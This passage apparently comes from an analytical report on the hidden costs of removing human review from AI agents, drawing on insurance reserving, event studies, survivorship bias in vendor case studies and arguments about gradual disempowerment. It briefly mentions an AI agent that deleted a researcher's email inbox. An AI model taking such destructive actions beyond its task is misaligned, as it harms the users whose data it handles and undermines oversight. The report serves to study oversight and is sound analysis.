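The records are close to what a researcher would need to estimate the return. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm analysis, reports that they include projected cost savings, staff pay and performance reviews, with some documents dating back to January 2017. The court wanted the older documents as a baseline, partly because a Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it started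 using naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, and its software. But a before-and-after comparison has the same weaknesses in court as in a company report, and these documents will not become public.

The UnitedHealth case also shows that a late cost may not depend on the number of errors. The surviving claims concern the insurer's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, a brief from August 2026, the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review. A retailer might similarly sell 200,000 memberships with a promise that a person checks every disputed refund. If a court valued that promise at $3 per member, dropping the check would cost $600,000 even if the agent never made a mistake, and the calculation of gain per decision would not include that cost.

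### Estimating costs before anyone claims them

Insurers have the same problem with many of the policies they sell, because a claim may arrive long after the event that caused it. They estimate the cost of unreported claims from how quickly they paid claims from earlier years.

As an invented example, suppose a firm groups its legal and compensation payments by the year of the decision that caused them. At the end of 2025, its records look like this:

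| Year of decision | Paid by end of year 1 | Paid by end of year 2 | Paid by end of year 3 | Paid by end of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2023 | $120,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 | |
| 2024 | $150,000 | $450,000 | | |
| 2025 | $200,000 | | | |

The total triples in the second year, doubles in the third and grows by two thirds in the fourth. If no payments follow after that, the firm has paid 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the eventual cost by the end of years one to four. It can then estimate the cost of its 2025 decisions:

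eventual cost = amount paid so far / share usually paid by this point.

That gives $200,000 / 0.10, or $2 million, of which $1.8 million is still to come. If the firm has set aside $600,000 of that for claims customers have already made, the other $1.2 million is its estimate for claims it hasn't heard about.

The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed share in the first year. If the true first-year share for 2025 is 5%, the eventual cost is $4 million, and the firm has set aside far too little. An error of the same size matters much less later. If the true share at the end of year three is 55% and the firm assumes 60%, its estimate is only 8% too low.

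Removing review could cause this mistake. Suppose the firm dropped its reviewers at the start of 2025. Its payment pattern then comes from years when reviewers noticed problems early and the firm settled them quickly. Without reviewers, people discover errors later, so the firm pays a smaller share in the first year, and the method would treat that delay as a lower cost.

### Why AI decisions have no reliable payment pattern

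To use the method, a firm needs several years of decisions made by a system similar to its current one, and it must know their full cost. Lenders are better placed than most firms to meet this requirement. The car lender that tested automated underwriting could track defaults for three years on loans with fixed repayment dates. Retailers have no comparable history for agents that pay refunds without human review.

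They may not get one soon, because agents change so quickly. Trout and colleagues expect insurers' accumulated loss data to lose its value for the same reason. ArentFox Schiff points out that the software in the UnitedHealth case predates the current generation of AI. If the case goes to trial in December 2027, the timing of any resulting payment will be weak evidence of how long claims against a 2026 agent take.

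Group lawsuits are also badly suited to the method, because they may cost nothing in damages for years and then require one large payment. Workday and UnitedHealth have paid no damages so far, and zero divided by any share is still zero. Insurers can avoid this by starting with a guess at the total cost:

eventual cost = amount paid so far + (1 − share usually paid by this point) × initial guess.

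If a firm has paid nothing by the time 10% of the total is usually paid, an initial guess of $2 million gives an estimate of $1.8 million in costs still to come. That is more sensible than zero, but it depends almost entirely on the initial guess.

A single ruling can also greatly change the number of claimants. Workday says the groups its opponents want to represent could include millions of applicants. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the 15,000 who have already joined the case. The eventual cost depends heavily on which side's argument the judge accepts, and a firm can't predict that from a history of small, separate claims.

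Claims involving AI agents may also take longer to settle because it is hard to establish what happened. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, discusses an agent that deleted a Meta researcher's email inbox. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent did and why. Li says such risks are difficult to price because records are thin and agents behave unpredictably.

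### Measuring damage to reputation

Damage to reputation is harder to measure than legal costs because it never appears as a bill. For listed companies, researchers often use an event study, which compares the share price with what it would probably have done without the bad news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α and β, estimated from an earlier period, describe how the shares usually move. Suppose a retailer worth $2 billion falls 3% on the day a newspaper reports its agent's errors, while the market falls 1%. If α is zero and β is one, the abnormal return is −2%, or a loss of $40 million. But if the shares typically move by 2% a day apart from market movements, a fall at least this large happens by chance on about one day in six. An error that costs the retailer $1 million, or 0.05% of its value, would be too small to detect.

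Averaging over many firms reduces the noise. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found in 2004 that companies lost an average of about 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing an internet security breach. This is a useful benchmark, but AI errors could be quite different. Many never become public, so a study of those that do would probably cover the worst ones.

A fall in share price reflects more than damage to a firm's reputation. Investors also allow for expected fines, settlements and repairs, so a firm that adds the fall to its later legal bills counts some costs twice. Knight Capital lost about three quarters of its market value, roughly $750 million, in the two days after its software failure. This was well above its trading loss. The difference reflected both fear of bankruptcy and the possible loss of customers, and we can't tell from the share price how much was due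 to each.

UnitedHealth would be an especially poor subject for an event study. *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026) reports that shareholders also accuse the company of closing an internal audit of Medicare billing and ignoring security lapses before a huge cyberattack. News about nH Predict came out gradually, through press reports, a Senate report and several court rulings, so no single day's change in share price shows how much investors thought nH Predict would cost the company.

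A firm can measure some of the damage more directly from its own customers. Suppose that removing review at the refund desk causes 3,600 additional wrongful refusals a year, that 30% of those customers never return, and that 20% of similar customers leave anyway. The errors then drive away 360 customers a year. If each would have brought in $150 of future profit, the firm loses $54,000 a year. It should count this loss only if its $80 average cost per error doesn't already include it. This method doesn't count people who heard about the errors and never became customers.

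Complaints arrive sooner, but their number depends on how easy it is to complain and whether customers expect an answer. If the agent that makes the decisions also handles complaints about them, a fall in complaints may just mean that people have given up.

Customers may be more forgiving of software than of staff. In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi report experiments in which people reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did, because they held the algorithm less responsible. The reaction was worse when the algorithm seemed more human, so a refund chatbot with a human first name might lose some of this advantage. The experiments measured attitudes towards brands, and customers who react less negatively may still shop elsewhere.

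### Reasons to count late costs at less than face value

A cost due in four years is worth less today than the same cost due now. If the $2 million in the example falls due at the end of years one to four, it is worth about $1.59 million today at an interest rate of 8%, which is still more than the $940,000 the refund desk saves in a year by removing review. A single payment of $2 million would have to be nearly ten years away to be worth less than that saving. A delay that long is possible, since Mobley's first applications are already about eight years old, but courts may add interest to old damages.

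Many lawsuits fail, at least in part. Judges dismissed some of the claims against both Workday and UnitedHealth, and either company could still win. But a firm that lowers an estimate based on a payment pattern to allow for failed claims would be counting them twice, because the pattern includes only money that firms actually paid.

Other parties may pay part of these late costs. Mobley sued the software vendor rather than the employers that rejected him, although Li notes that a 2024 ruling in the case left open the possibility that both are liable. A firm's insurer might also cover part of the cost, unless the policy excludes AI. In the refund example, removing review would still be profitable after discounting if others paid more than about 41% of the late costs.

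### Managers who leave before the bills arrive

Suppose the refund desk's decisions without review cause $2 million of late costs each year, with the same payment pattern, and that keeping review would have prevented all of them. The accounts would then show:

| Year after removal | Saving | Late costs paid | Result for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $940,000 | $200,000 | +$740,000 | +$740,000 |
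| 2 | $940,000 | $600,000 | +$340,000 | +$1,080,000 |
| 3 | $940,000 | $1,200,000 | −$260,000 | +$820,000 |
| 4 | $940,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,060,000 | −$240,000 |

A manager who changes jobs after two years can report a gain of $1.08 million, although the firm still has $3.2 million in costs to pay. If customers haven't discovered the errors, the manager may sincerely believe that the change worked.

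The firm could charge each department for its expected late costs in the year the department makes the decisions, or hold back part of a manager's bonus until more of the costs are known. Holding back the bonus is probably more practical, because firms don't yet have the payment pattern they would need to estimate late costs.

If the manager's successor restored review at the end of year four, the firm would stop creating new late costs but give up the annual saving, and bills from earlier decisions would keep arriving. It would lose $1.8 million in year five, compared with $1.06 million if the agent kept working alone. Annual results would not be better with review until year seven, by which time the successor may have left too.

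## Judging published success stories and vendor case studies

A manager who left the refund desk after two years could truthfully tell a conference that removing human review had gained the firm $1.08 million. The successor, who has to deal with the costs that appear later, has little reason to give a talk, so outsiders mostly hear from the first manager.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a practice from the cases that remain visible after failures have dropped out. Jerker Denrell's 2003 paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* explains how it misleads managers. Companies learn by watching other companies, but they can watch only those that still exist, and business books and the press concentrate on the successful ones. Denrell shows that a risky practice can then seem to improve performance even if it is unrelated to performance among all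 the firms that tried it.

A risky practice tends to produce very good or very bad results, while a cautious one produces results near the middle. Firms with very bad results close or change course. The firms still following the risky practice are then mostly the lucky ones, so they do better on average than the cautious firms.

Suppose 1,000 firms remove review from their refund desks, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of the $20 million fraud, which forces it to close. After five years, about 774 firms are left. Each has gained $4.7 million and never had a serious loss. A researcher who interviewed all 774 would conclude that removing review is worth $940,000 a year. With the fraud losses included, the expected return per firm was −$60,000 for each year it operated.

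Firms can also drop out of a sample without closing. The Zhejiang lender that brought back its loan officers would be missing from any list of lenders that let an AI system decide alone. According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell thinks this loss of data is at least half the problem. The rest is psychological, since people call a gamble visionary when it works and reckless when it fails. The idea came to him at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs. They were persistent and good at winning support for doubtful projects, but he thought people would need the same traits to fail spectacularly.

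Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed participants five startups worth more than $1 billion, each of which had both college graduates and dropouts among its founders. Some participants saw only the graduates, and others saw only the dropouts. Participants had to acknowledge that counterexamples existed before they bet on what kind of founder would build the next such company. Those who had seen dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout. An executive with more at stake than the study's $1 prize might think harder, but real success stories are also more persuasive than a table of names.

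### Two hundred firms

Suppose 200 firms remove human review. Profit rises by 10% at 30% of them, doesn't change at 50%, and falls by 15% at the other 20%, so the average effect is zero. Half the firms whose profit rose publish their results, and so do 5% of the other firms. Separately, journalists find half the firms whose profit fell and 5% of the other firms.

| Effect on profit | All firms | Firms that publish | Firms in the news |
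|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| None | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| −15% | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 37 | 28 |
| Average effect | 0% | +7.3% | −9.6% |

Someone who reads only company publications would think that removing review raises profit by about 7%, while someone who reads only the news would think it lowers profit by about 10%, even though the stories in both are true. Published reversals are no more representative than published successes, although readers may trust them more because the company did not want to publicise them.

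Collecting more stories doesn't help. With 2,000 firms there would be 370 publications, and their average would still be +7.3%. Averaging both kinds of story gives the right answer in this example only because the two errors are the same size. If journalists found a quarter of the losers instead of half, the combined average would be +2.7%.

Anyone who knew the publication rates could correct the average by counting each published winner twice and each of the other published firms twenty times. This would recover the original 60, 100 and 40 firms. But nobody knows the rates, and even with them, the estimate for losing firms would depend on the two that published.

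In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 people, and that it expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024). The $40 million was a forecast, since the assistant had been in full use for about a month. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had cut too deep and was hiring people again, according to Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026). But by the third quarter of 2025, Klarna was claiming that the assistant did the work of 853 people and had saved about $60 million, according to Twig's *What Klarna's AI Did in 30 Days*. The sources for these later events are both vendor blogs. The rehiring doesn't show that the assistant lost money, but we also can't tell from the $60 million how much its mistakes cost.

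Companies that describe their AI agents in public often sell them too. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, interviewed executives at four companies that ranked highly for their use of agents. They included Salesforce, which sells the agents it uses, and Adobe, which builds agents into its products. The executives were fairly open about early mistakes, and one at Salesforce said the company had chased too much at once, but these were all failures from which the companies recovered. Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company, reported significant savings after agents processed about $500 million of invoices, but the article gives no figure for the savings.

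Surveys can also leave out firms that abandoned their agents. CCW Digital's *From Deflection Tool to Resolution Engine* describes a survey in which 96% of organisations said that returns on their agents had met or exceeded expectations, but it covered only organisations with agents in active use. SoundHound AI, a vendor, commissioned the survey, according to Enterprise DNA. Some evidence also suggests that firms with good results are more likely to report them. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, describes a survey in which 85% of firms that formally reported the value of their AI to boards or investors claimed high value, compared with 15% of firms that neither measured nor reported it. Measuring may itself improve results, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

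### How Forrester estimates a return

A vendor that wants a number for its sales team can buy a Total Economic Impact study from Forrester, a research and advisory company. Forrester's consultants interview the vendor's staff, Forrester's own analysts and a few of the vendor's customers. They combine the customers into one imaginary "composite" organisation and build a financial model of its costs and benefits. They then lower the benefits and raise the costs to allow for risk, and discount both to present values. The return is

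return on investment = (benefits − costs) / costs.

Forrester (2022) applied the method to the studies it sells by interviewing eight companies that had bought them. It put the fee for a standard study, with four customer interviews and an infographic, at $125,000. Finding customers with a strong before-and-after story was one of the slowest steps and took some vendors eight weeks. Forrester recommends having candidates in mind, and possibly vetting them, before the project starts. One buyer said its study had influenced 233 possible sales worth $19 million within five months. Forrester calculated that buying a study returns 134%.

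When a vendor chooses which customers are studied, a product that does nothing on average can appear to have a high return. Suppose a vendor has 50 customers whose returns are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the vendor picks the six with the highest returns, their average will be about 16%. Even if Forrester interviewed all six and recorded their returns accurately, its figure would be far too high for customers as a whole.

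The same kind of selection has distorted rankings of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models, let a few companies test several versions privately and submit only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Testing several versions could improve a company's ranking even if the models were identical.

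Salesforce commissioned Forrester's study of AI agents, *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Agentforce For Customer Service* (2025), and supplied the names of the six executives Forrester interviewed. Their organisations ranged from a healthcare company with 10 to 20 employees to an education company with 17,000. Several had joined test programmes for the product and received discounted help installing it. Salesforce reviewed the study, but Forrester kept editorial control and says it doesn't accept changes that contradict its findings.

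The composite has 50 customer service representatives and receives 500,000 cases in the first year, growing by 5% a year. The agent closes 25% of cases without a person in the first year, 30% in the second and 35% in the third. A case takes a representative 8 minutes. For cases that still reach a person, the agent saves half of that time and another 2 minutes of paperwork. The first year's saving is therefore

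125,000 × 8 minutes + 375,000 × 6 minutes = 54,167 hours,

which is worth $1,245,833 at $23 an hour. Forrester takes 15% off for risk, and adds 10% to the cost of the software and 15% to the cost of the staff who install and manage it. Over three years the benefits come to $2.80 million and the costs to $564,000, a return of 396%.

The risk adjustment does change the result, since the return would have been 549% without it. But it only scales the costs and benefits already in the model, so a cost that nobody listed is still zero after Forrester adds 15%.

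The 396% figure also provides little evidence about the effect of removing review. About 63% of the benefit comes from helping representatives work faster on cases they still handle, and only 37% comes from cases the agent closes alone.

### What the usual measures leave out

The share of cases an agent closes without a person is often called the deflection rate. It counts customers who gave up the same way as those who got an answer, so someone who abandons a chat and phones the next day may appear as one closed case and one new one. An agent could also have a deflection rate of 100% if it paid every refund claim, valid or not.

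Firms can improve the measure by excluding cases where the customer comes back, much as Alibaba's trial tracked repeat contacts. The improved measure still misses overpayments, because overpaid customers don't complain.

The other usual measure is hours saved multiplied by the wage. Vendors often calculate the hours from the average case, although an agent probably closes the easiest ones. If the cases in the Salesforce study that no longer reach a person would have taken only 4 minutes each, the estimated saving on them halves. But the cases left for representatives must then be longer than average, and if the agent still halves their handling time, it saves more on each. The total saving in the first year therefore falls by only about 8%.

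Converting hours into dollars matters more. The 54,167 hours are the working time of about 26 full-time employees, or half the composite's representatives. Each hour is worth $23 only if the firm stops paying for it or gives the representatives equally valuable work. One interviewed executive said the agent let his company grow without hiring, but 5% growth in cases would require only two or three more representatives a year.

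Forrester has a standard way to handle this. In its 2022 study, it counted only 50% of the time that salespeople saved, assuming they would use only half of it productively. The Salesforce study has no such reduction. Applying the same 50% would halve the benefits to $1.4 million and cut the return from 396% to 148%.

### The Salesforce study with the missing costs

The study's cost tables include software, installation, training and management, but not human review, repeat contacts or mistakes. The calculation below adds these three costs for the cases that the agent closes alone, using the refund desk's figures where the study has none.

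| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed without a person, years 1 to 3 | 125,000, 157,500 and 192,938 | Forrester |
| Cost of a representative's time | $23 an hour | Forrester |
| Closed cases that come back to a representative | 15% | Assumed |
| Time to handle a returning case | 8 minutes | Assumed equal to Forrester's average case |
| Time to review a case before the agent acts | 2 minutes | Assumed |
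| Error rate | 2% | Assumed |
| Loss per uncaught error | $80 | Assumed |
| Catch rate | 60% | Assumed |

Human representatives also make mistakes and cause repeat calls, so the 15% and the 2% include only problems that would not have occurred if a person had handled the case. The added costs use Forrester's 10% discount rate, with no further adjustment for risk.

| Present value over three years | No review | Every closed case reviewed |
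|---|---|---|
| Net benefit as published | $2,236,000 | $2,236,000 |
| Repeat contacts | −$179,000 | −$179,000 |
| Review | $0 | −$298,000 |
| Uncaught errors | −$622,000 | −$249,000 |
| Net benefit after these costs | $1,435,000 | $1,510,000 |

On these assumptions, a firm still gains from buying the product but loses money by removing review. A firm that reviewed every closed case would be $75,000 better off than one that reviewed none. If an error costs $40 instead of $80, the firm without review is ahead by about $112,000. The two firms do equally well when an error costs about $64. The study omits the cost of an error, so its 396% figure is compatible with either a gain or a loss from removing review.

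The cases that the agent closes alone look much less profitable than the product as a whole. After Forrester's risk adjustment, they save $1.01 million in labour. Repeat contacts and uncaught errors reduce that to about $213,000, before the cost of the software and the people who run it. The firm loses money on these cases if they account for more than about 38% of the product's total cost.

The percentage return also depends on how errors are counted. The return without review is 121% if errors count as costs and 254% if they count as a reduction in benefits. The net benefit in dollars is the same either way, which is a good reason to use it to compare case studies.

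Valuing saved time at 50%, as Forrester did in 2022, leaves a net benefit of about $125,000 without review and $200,000 with it. But the published figure could also be too low. One company in the study reduced its average waiting time by 70%, and Forrester didn't put a value on shorter waits or on customers who stayed because of them. Readers who distrust these assumptions can calculate a break-even point instead. The published figure would fall to zero if the omitted costs, less any omitted benefits, averaged $5.75 per closed case.

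Forrester advises readers to replace its inputs with their own estimates. A firm that did so and added the missing lines would learn much more from the study than from its headline percentage alone. The format is still used for AI agents, as in Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft’s Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), which Microsoft commissioned.

### Evidence on sponsorship

Medicine has the most evidence on whether sponsors get better results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review (Lundh et al.), combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results that favoured the product (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times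 as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

The usual flaws in study design didn't explain the difference in results between sponsored studies and others. Sponsored studies were about as good on most of the standard checks, and better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who examined only the quality of each study would miss the bias. Sponsors may choose favourable comparisons or leave disappointing studies unpublished. Or companies may mostly pay to test products they already have good reason to think will work.

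Education research offers a way to separate these explanations, because developers and independent researchers often test the same teaching programme. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, found that studies by or for a programme's developer reported effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same programme, a difference that better products can't explain. They also found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results, which they may be free to do when they paid for the study.

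The evidence for software is thinner. Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025), in *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, examined 28 comparisons from trials of digital treatments for insomnia. Trials with more developer involvement didn't report significantly larger effects, although sponsored trials tended to be of lower quality. With only 28 comparisons, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

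Reviews of medical AI have counted how many studies are independent of the vendor, but have not compared their results with those of vendor-linked studies. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 products on sale in Europe. Only 45% of the newer papers were independent of the vendor. About 24% went beyond technical performance and accuracy to study effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers AI for images of the eye, found that 38% of 131 studies were independent.

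AI coding assistants are closer to the automation that most firms are buying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of the assistants' effect on productivity from 14 studies. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported an average gain of 0.50, against 0.08 for the others, though that difference could be due to chance. The meta-analysis didn't compare vendor-funded studies with independent ones.

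No study appears to have tested whether vendors report higher returns from AI agents than independent researchers do. The results from medicine and education make it likely that they do, but dividing Forrester's 396% by 1.7 would not give a valid correction, because that ratio describes effects on students' test scores and a case study with six hand-picked customers has fewer safeguards than a controlled trial.

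### What vendors can do better than outsiders

The best reason to read vendor studies is that vendors have the data. A company that sells refund agents to 500 retailers can see every decision logged, which retailers switched off human review, and which cancelled. An independent researcher may spend a year negotiating for access to one retailer's data.

Some companies also publish proper experiments. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI in software development, calls GitHub's controlled studies of its own coding assistant methodologically rigorous but advises readers to take the funding into account. It gives the same warning about McKinsey, which publishes estimates of AI's productivity benefits and sells advice on adopting AI.

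Companies sometimes publish findings that don't suit them, such as the lower ratings of Alibaba's best employees or Lewis and Rao's results on advertising. A company's randomised trial deserves more weight than an independent consultant's interviews with a few satisfied customers. But the trial needs a plan published beforehand, because otherwise nobody can tell how many other trials the company ran without reporting them.

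A vendor could fix much of the selection problem without running an experiment. It could publish the full range of results across all customers that signed up in a given quarter, including those that later cancelled. If that is too much work, it could let Forrester draw six names at random from its customer list. The average of six random customers would be imprecise, but it could be too low as well as too high.

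### Questions for any case study

Five questions bring out most of these problems. The table applies them to the Salesforce study and, for contrast, to Alibaba's trial.

| Question | Salesforce study | Alibaba trial |
|---|---|---|
| Which deployments were eligible? | Salesforce's customers, without a total | 5,940 employees with less than a year in the job |
| Who chose this one? | Salesforce supplied the names | Alibaba chose the workplace, and chance decided who got the assistant |
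| What was the comparison? | Customers' accounts of how they worked before | Employees without the assistant in the same weeks |
| How long did it last? | First-year experience, extended to three years in a model | Four weeks |
| Which losses did it count? | None from errors or repeat contacts | Lower ratings and repeat contacts within three days, but no mistaken refunds |

A case study with poor answers can still be useful. The Salesforce study gives a plausible software price and installation time, which a retailer could use in its own calculation. It also shows that some companies are satisfied. It can't give an average return, because nobody outside Salesforce knows how many customers had worse results.

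A retailer thinking of buying an agent because six customers are satisfied with it can ask to speak to two that cancelled. Similar questions help with stories of failure. If a competitor's agent makes an expensive mistake, the retailer should ask how many other competitors use the same agent, and whether a reviewer would have caught the error, before restoring its own reviewers.

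## From one firm's return to a competitive handicap

A retailer that keeps its refund reviewers may be willing to give up $940,000 a year if it expects its rivals' mistakes to hurt them eventually. It has more reason to worry if those rivals use the savings to cut prices and take its customers before then. Review is then a competitive handicap, meaning that firms that keep it suffer a lasting loss of market position to firms that don't.

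Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* as part of a larger argument that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. They argue that as AI systems come to make better and faster business decisions, competition will push companies to hand decisions over to them, and companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind. They add that firms can expand AI labour faster than a human workforce, that regulation burdens employers of people more than users of AI, and that investors have reason to move their money towards AI early.

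### What the claim assumes

Keeping human review is a competitive handicap only if removing it raises a firm's long-run profit, even after rare or delayed losses. The gain has to come from removing review, since otherwise a firm could get the same gain by using the same AI and keeping its reviewers. It also has to be large enough to affect which firms grow, and firms with review must have no offsetting advantage, such as customers who prefer them. The law also has to permit removal. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mandates effective human oversight, which, where the rule applies, limits how far firms can compete by dropping it.

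Kulveit and colleagues support their case with reasoning and citations but offer no data on firms that kept or removed human review. A later version of their paper, *Position*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in a category for papers that argue for a view.

The claim is mostly about AI systems better than today's, so the lack of data weakens it less than it seems. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, argues that companies will need human oversight as long as people can compete with machines at some tasks, including monitoring, and predicts that oversight will erode with time. If the refund agent were wrong in 0.1% of cases instead of 2%, reviewers would prevent only about $0.05 of loss per refund at a cost of $1.90. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume that AI progress continues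 without interruption.

Speed may matter sooner than accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents already produce intermediate steps and output faster than people can meaningfully review them. A firm that insists on review can slow its agents down or let its reviewers skim. If they skim, the firm keeps up with its rivals but gets little protection from the review it pays for.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that competition pushes as hard as they suggest. It asks why the few dozen people in charge of the most powerful organisations would compete until they lost control, when truthful AI assistants could warn them of the danger. It accepts that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its owners didn't intend, would make this outcome more likely. The objection seems weaker for ordinary firms. A retailer's owners don't lose control of the company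 by letting an agent pay $60 refunds, so that fear gives them little reason to hold back.

### Why a positive return may not handicap rivals

Rivals can copy a profitable practice. Suppose all the retailers in a market remove review within a year, and competition forces them to pass the saving of $0.94 per refund on to customers. Their profits go back to where they started. The return to removing review is still positive, because a firm that restored review while its rivals did not would lose $940,000 a year. But a before-and-after comparison of profits would show no gain, and no retailer would have fallen behind the others.

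A firm that removes human review later than its competitors loses the savings it could have made in the meantime, and possibly nothing else. If the refund desk can drop review next year as easily as this year, waiting costs $940,000. The firm's loss of market position lasts only if the early movers gained something it can't copy, such as customers who rarely switch shops.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a case in which copying leaves everyone worse off. Their firms replace workers with AI, which isn't the same as removing review, but the incentives are similar. A firm saves s on each task it automates. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales per automated task, but with N equal firms only ℓ/N of that falls on the firm that made the cut. Automating also gets harder as a firm does more of it, at a rate k. Each firm then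 automates a share of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N) / k,

while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. With many firms and the researchers' illustrative values, each firm automates twice as much as would be best for them jointly. Automating is the right choice for each firm whatever the others do, and yet all of them earn less than they would if they could agree to hold back.

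In the basic version of this model, a firm that refuses to automate earns less profit but sells as much as before, because output per firm is fixed. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI also raise output, each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals. They all automate more, and the gains cancel. Firms can therefore have a strong incentive to remove people even if no firm's market share changes.

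They also cite a result by Bastani and Cachon that would support Kulveit and colleagues' case. As AI becomes more reliable, giving people enough incentive to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive. The cost disadvantage of firms that insist on effective review could therefore grow.

An advantage that looks like a return to removing review may also come from the AI itself. Suppose each refund took $6.00 of labour before the refund desk had an agent. With an agent and a reviewer, each refund takes $1.50 of labour, so the agent saves $4.50, ignoring the price of the software. Removing the reviewer gains another $0.94. A firm with an unreviewed agent is then $5.44 per refund ahead of one with no agent, but only 17% of that lead comes from removing review. A rival could get the rest by adopting the agent and keeping its reviewers.

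Review can also bring in business. If each customer is worth $150 in future profit, the refund desk gains nothing by removing reviewers who win or keep about 6,300 extra customers a year. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults in which only 13.6% trusted AI with complex service requests. More than half would give an automated system no more than three minutes, but about 85% said they were at least somewhat likely to embrace one that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which commissioned the poll, sells AI service agents and benefits from that last finding. Still, customers seem to object to agents that don't work, and they would never see a reviewer who checks refunds behind the scenes.

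Business customers and insurers are more likely to ask about review. A hospital group could refuse to buy software from a company that lets agents change it unsupervised, and one such contract might be worth more than the reviewers' wages. An insurer could cover only reviewed decisions, and in the fraud example, losing cover was enough to make removing review unprofitable.

### Growing faster while risking failure

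A negative return doesn't rule out a handicap. Suppose that firms without review grow 3% a year faster than firms with it, but have a 4% chance each year of a loss that closes them. Their expected size after t years, relative to a firm that kept review, is

[(1 + g) × (1 − f)]^t,

where g is the extra growth and f is the yearly chance of failure.

| Years | Size of a surviving firm without review | Share that survive | Expected size, counting failures as zero |
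|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% larger | 82% | 5% lower |
| 10 | 34% larger | 66% | 11% lower |
| 20 | 81% larger | 44% | 20% lower |

Removing review lowers a firm's expected size if the annual chance of failure is above about 2.9%. But for the first 16 years, the typical firm that removed review is still in business and larger than rivals that kept it.

If the market began with 100 equal firms of each kind, the 66 or so largest after ten years would all be firms without review. But the combined market share of all the firms without review would have fallen from 50% to 47%. Review therefore looks like a handicap when firms are ranked by size, but not when the two groups' market shares are compared. The manager of a firm with review would have seen about two thirds of the firms without it grow larger than their own, and might have been fired as a result.

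This calculation leaves out imitation. Because of survivorship bias, managers and investors may keep starting firms that work without review, even though such firms often fail. Suppose investors replace every failed firm with a new one that also works without review and starts at the size of a reviewed firm. About 40 firms fail over the ten years, yet the market share of firms without review rises from 50% to 56%. Investors have in effect subsidised the practice by paying for the replacements.

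Owners may also gain from a practice that makes the firm less valuable, because they can't lose more than they put in. Suppose each firm in the example starts with assets of 100, half of them financed by lenders, and ignore interest. After ten years, a surviving firm without review is worth 134, which leaves 84 for its owners. Allowing for the chance of failure, the owners can expect 56, compared with 50 if the firm had kept review. They gain 12%, although the firm's expected value falls by 11%. The lenders can expect to get back only 33 of their 50.

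Lenders who understood the risk would charge more interest, which could eliminate the owners' gain. But they would need to know which borrowers had removed review and how dangerous that was, and they couldn't learn either from years of accounts that show no major losses. Owners can also gain from removing review when customers bear the losses. A retailer whose customers absorb the cost of its agent's mistakes can undercut one that pays for reviewers, even if the retailer and its customers together are worse off.

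### How strongly markets select

Lewis and Rao doubt that competition finds the right practice in advertising. Some economists expect it to do so even if no manager understands that practice, because firms that choose badly shrink or close. But when firms can't measure what their ads earn, Lewis and Rao argue, there is little "selective pressure" on how much they spend, so similar companies can hold very different beliefs for years.

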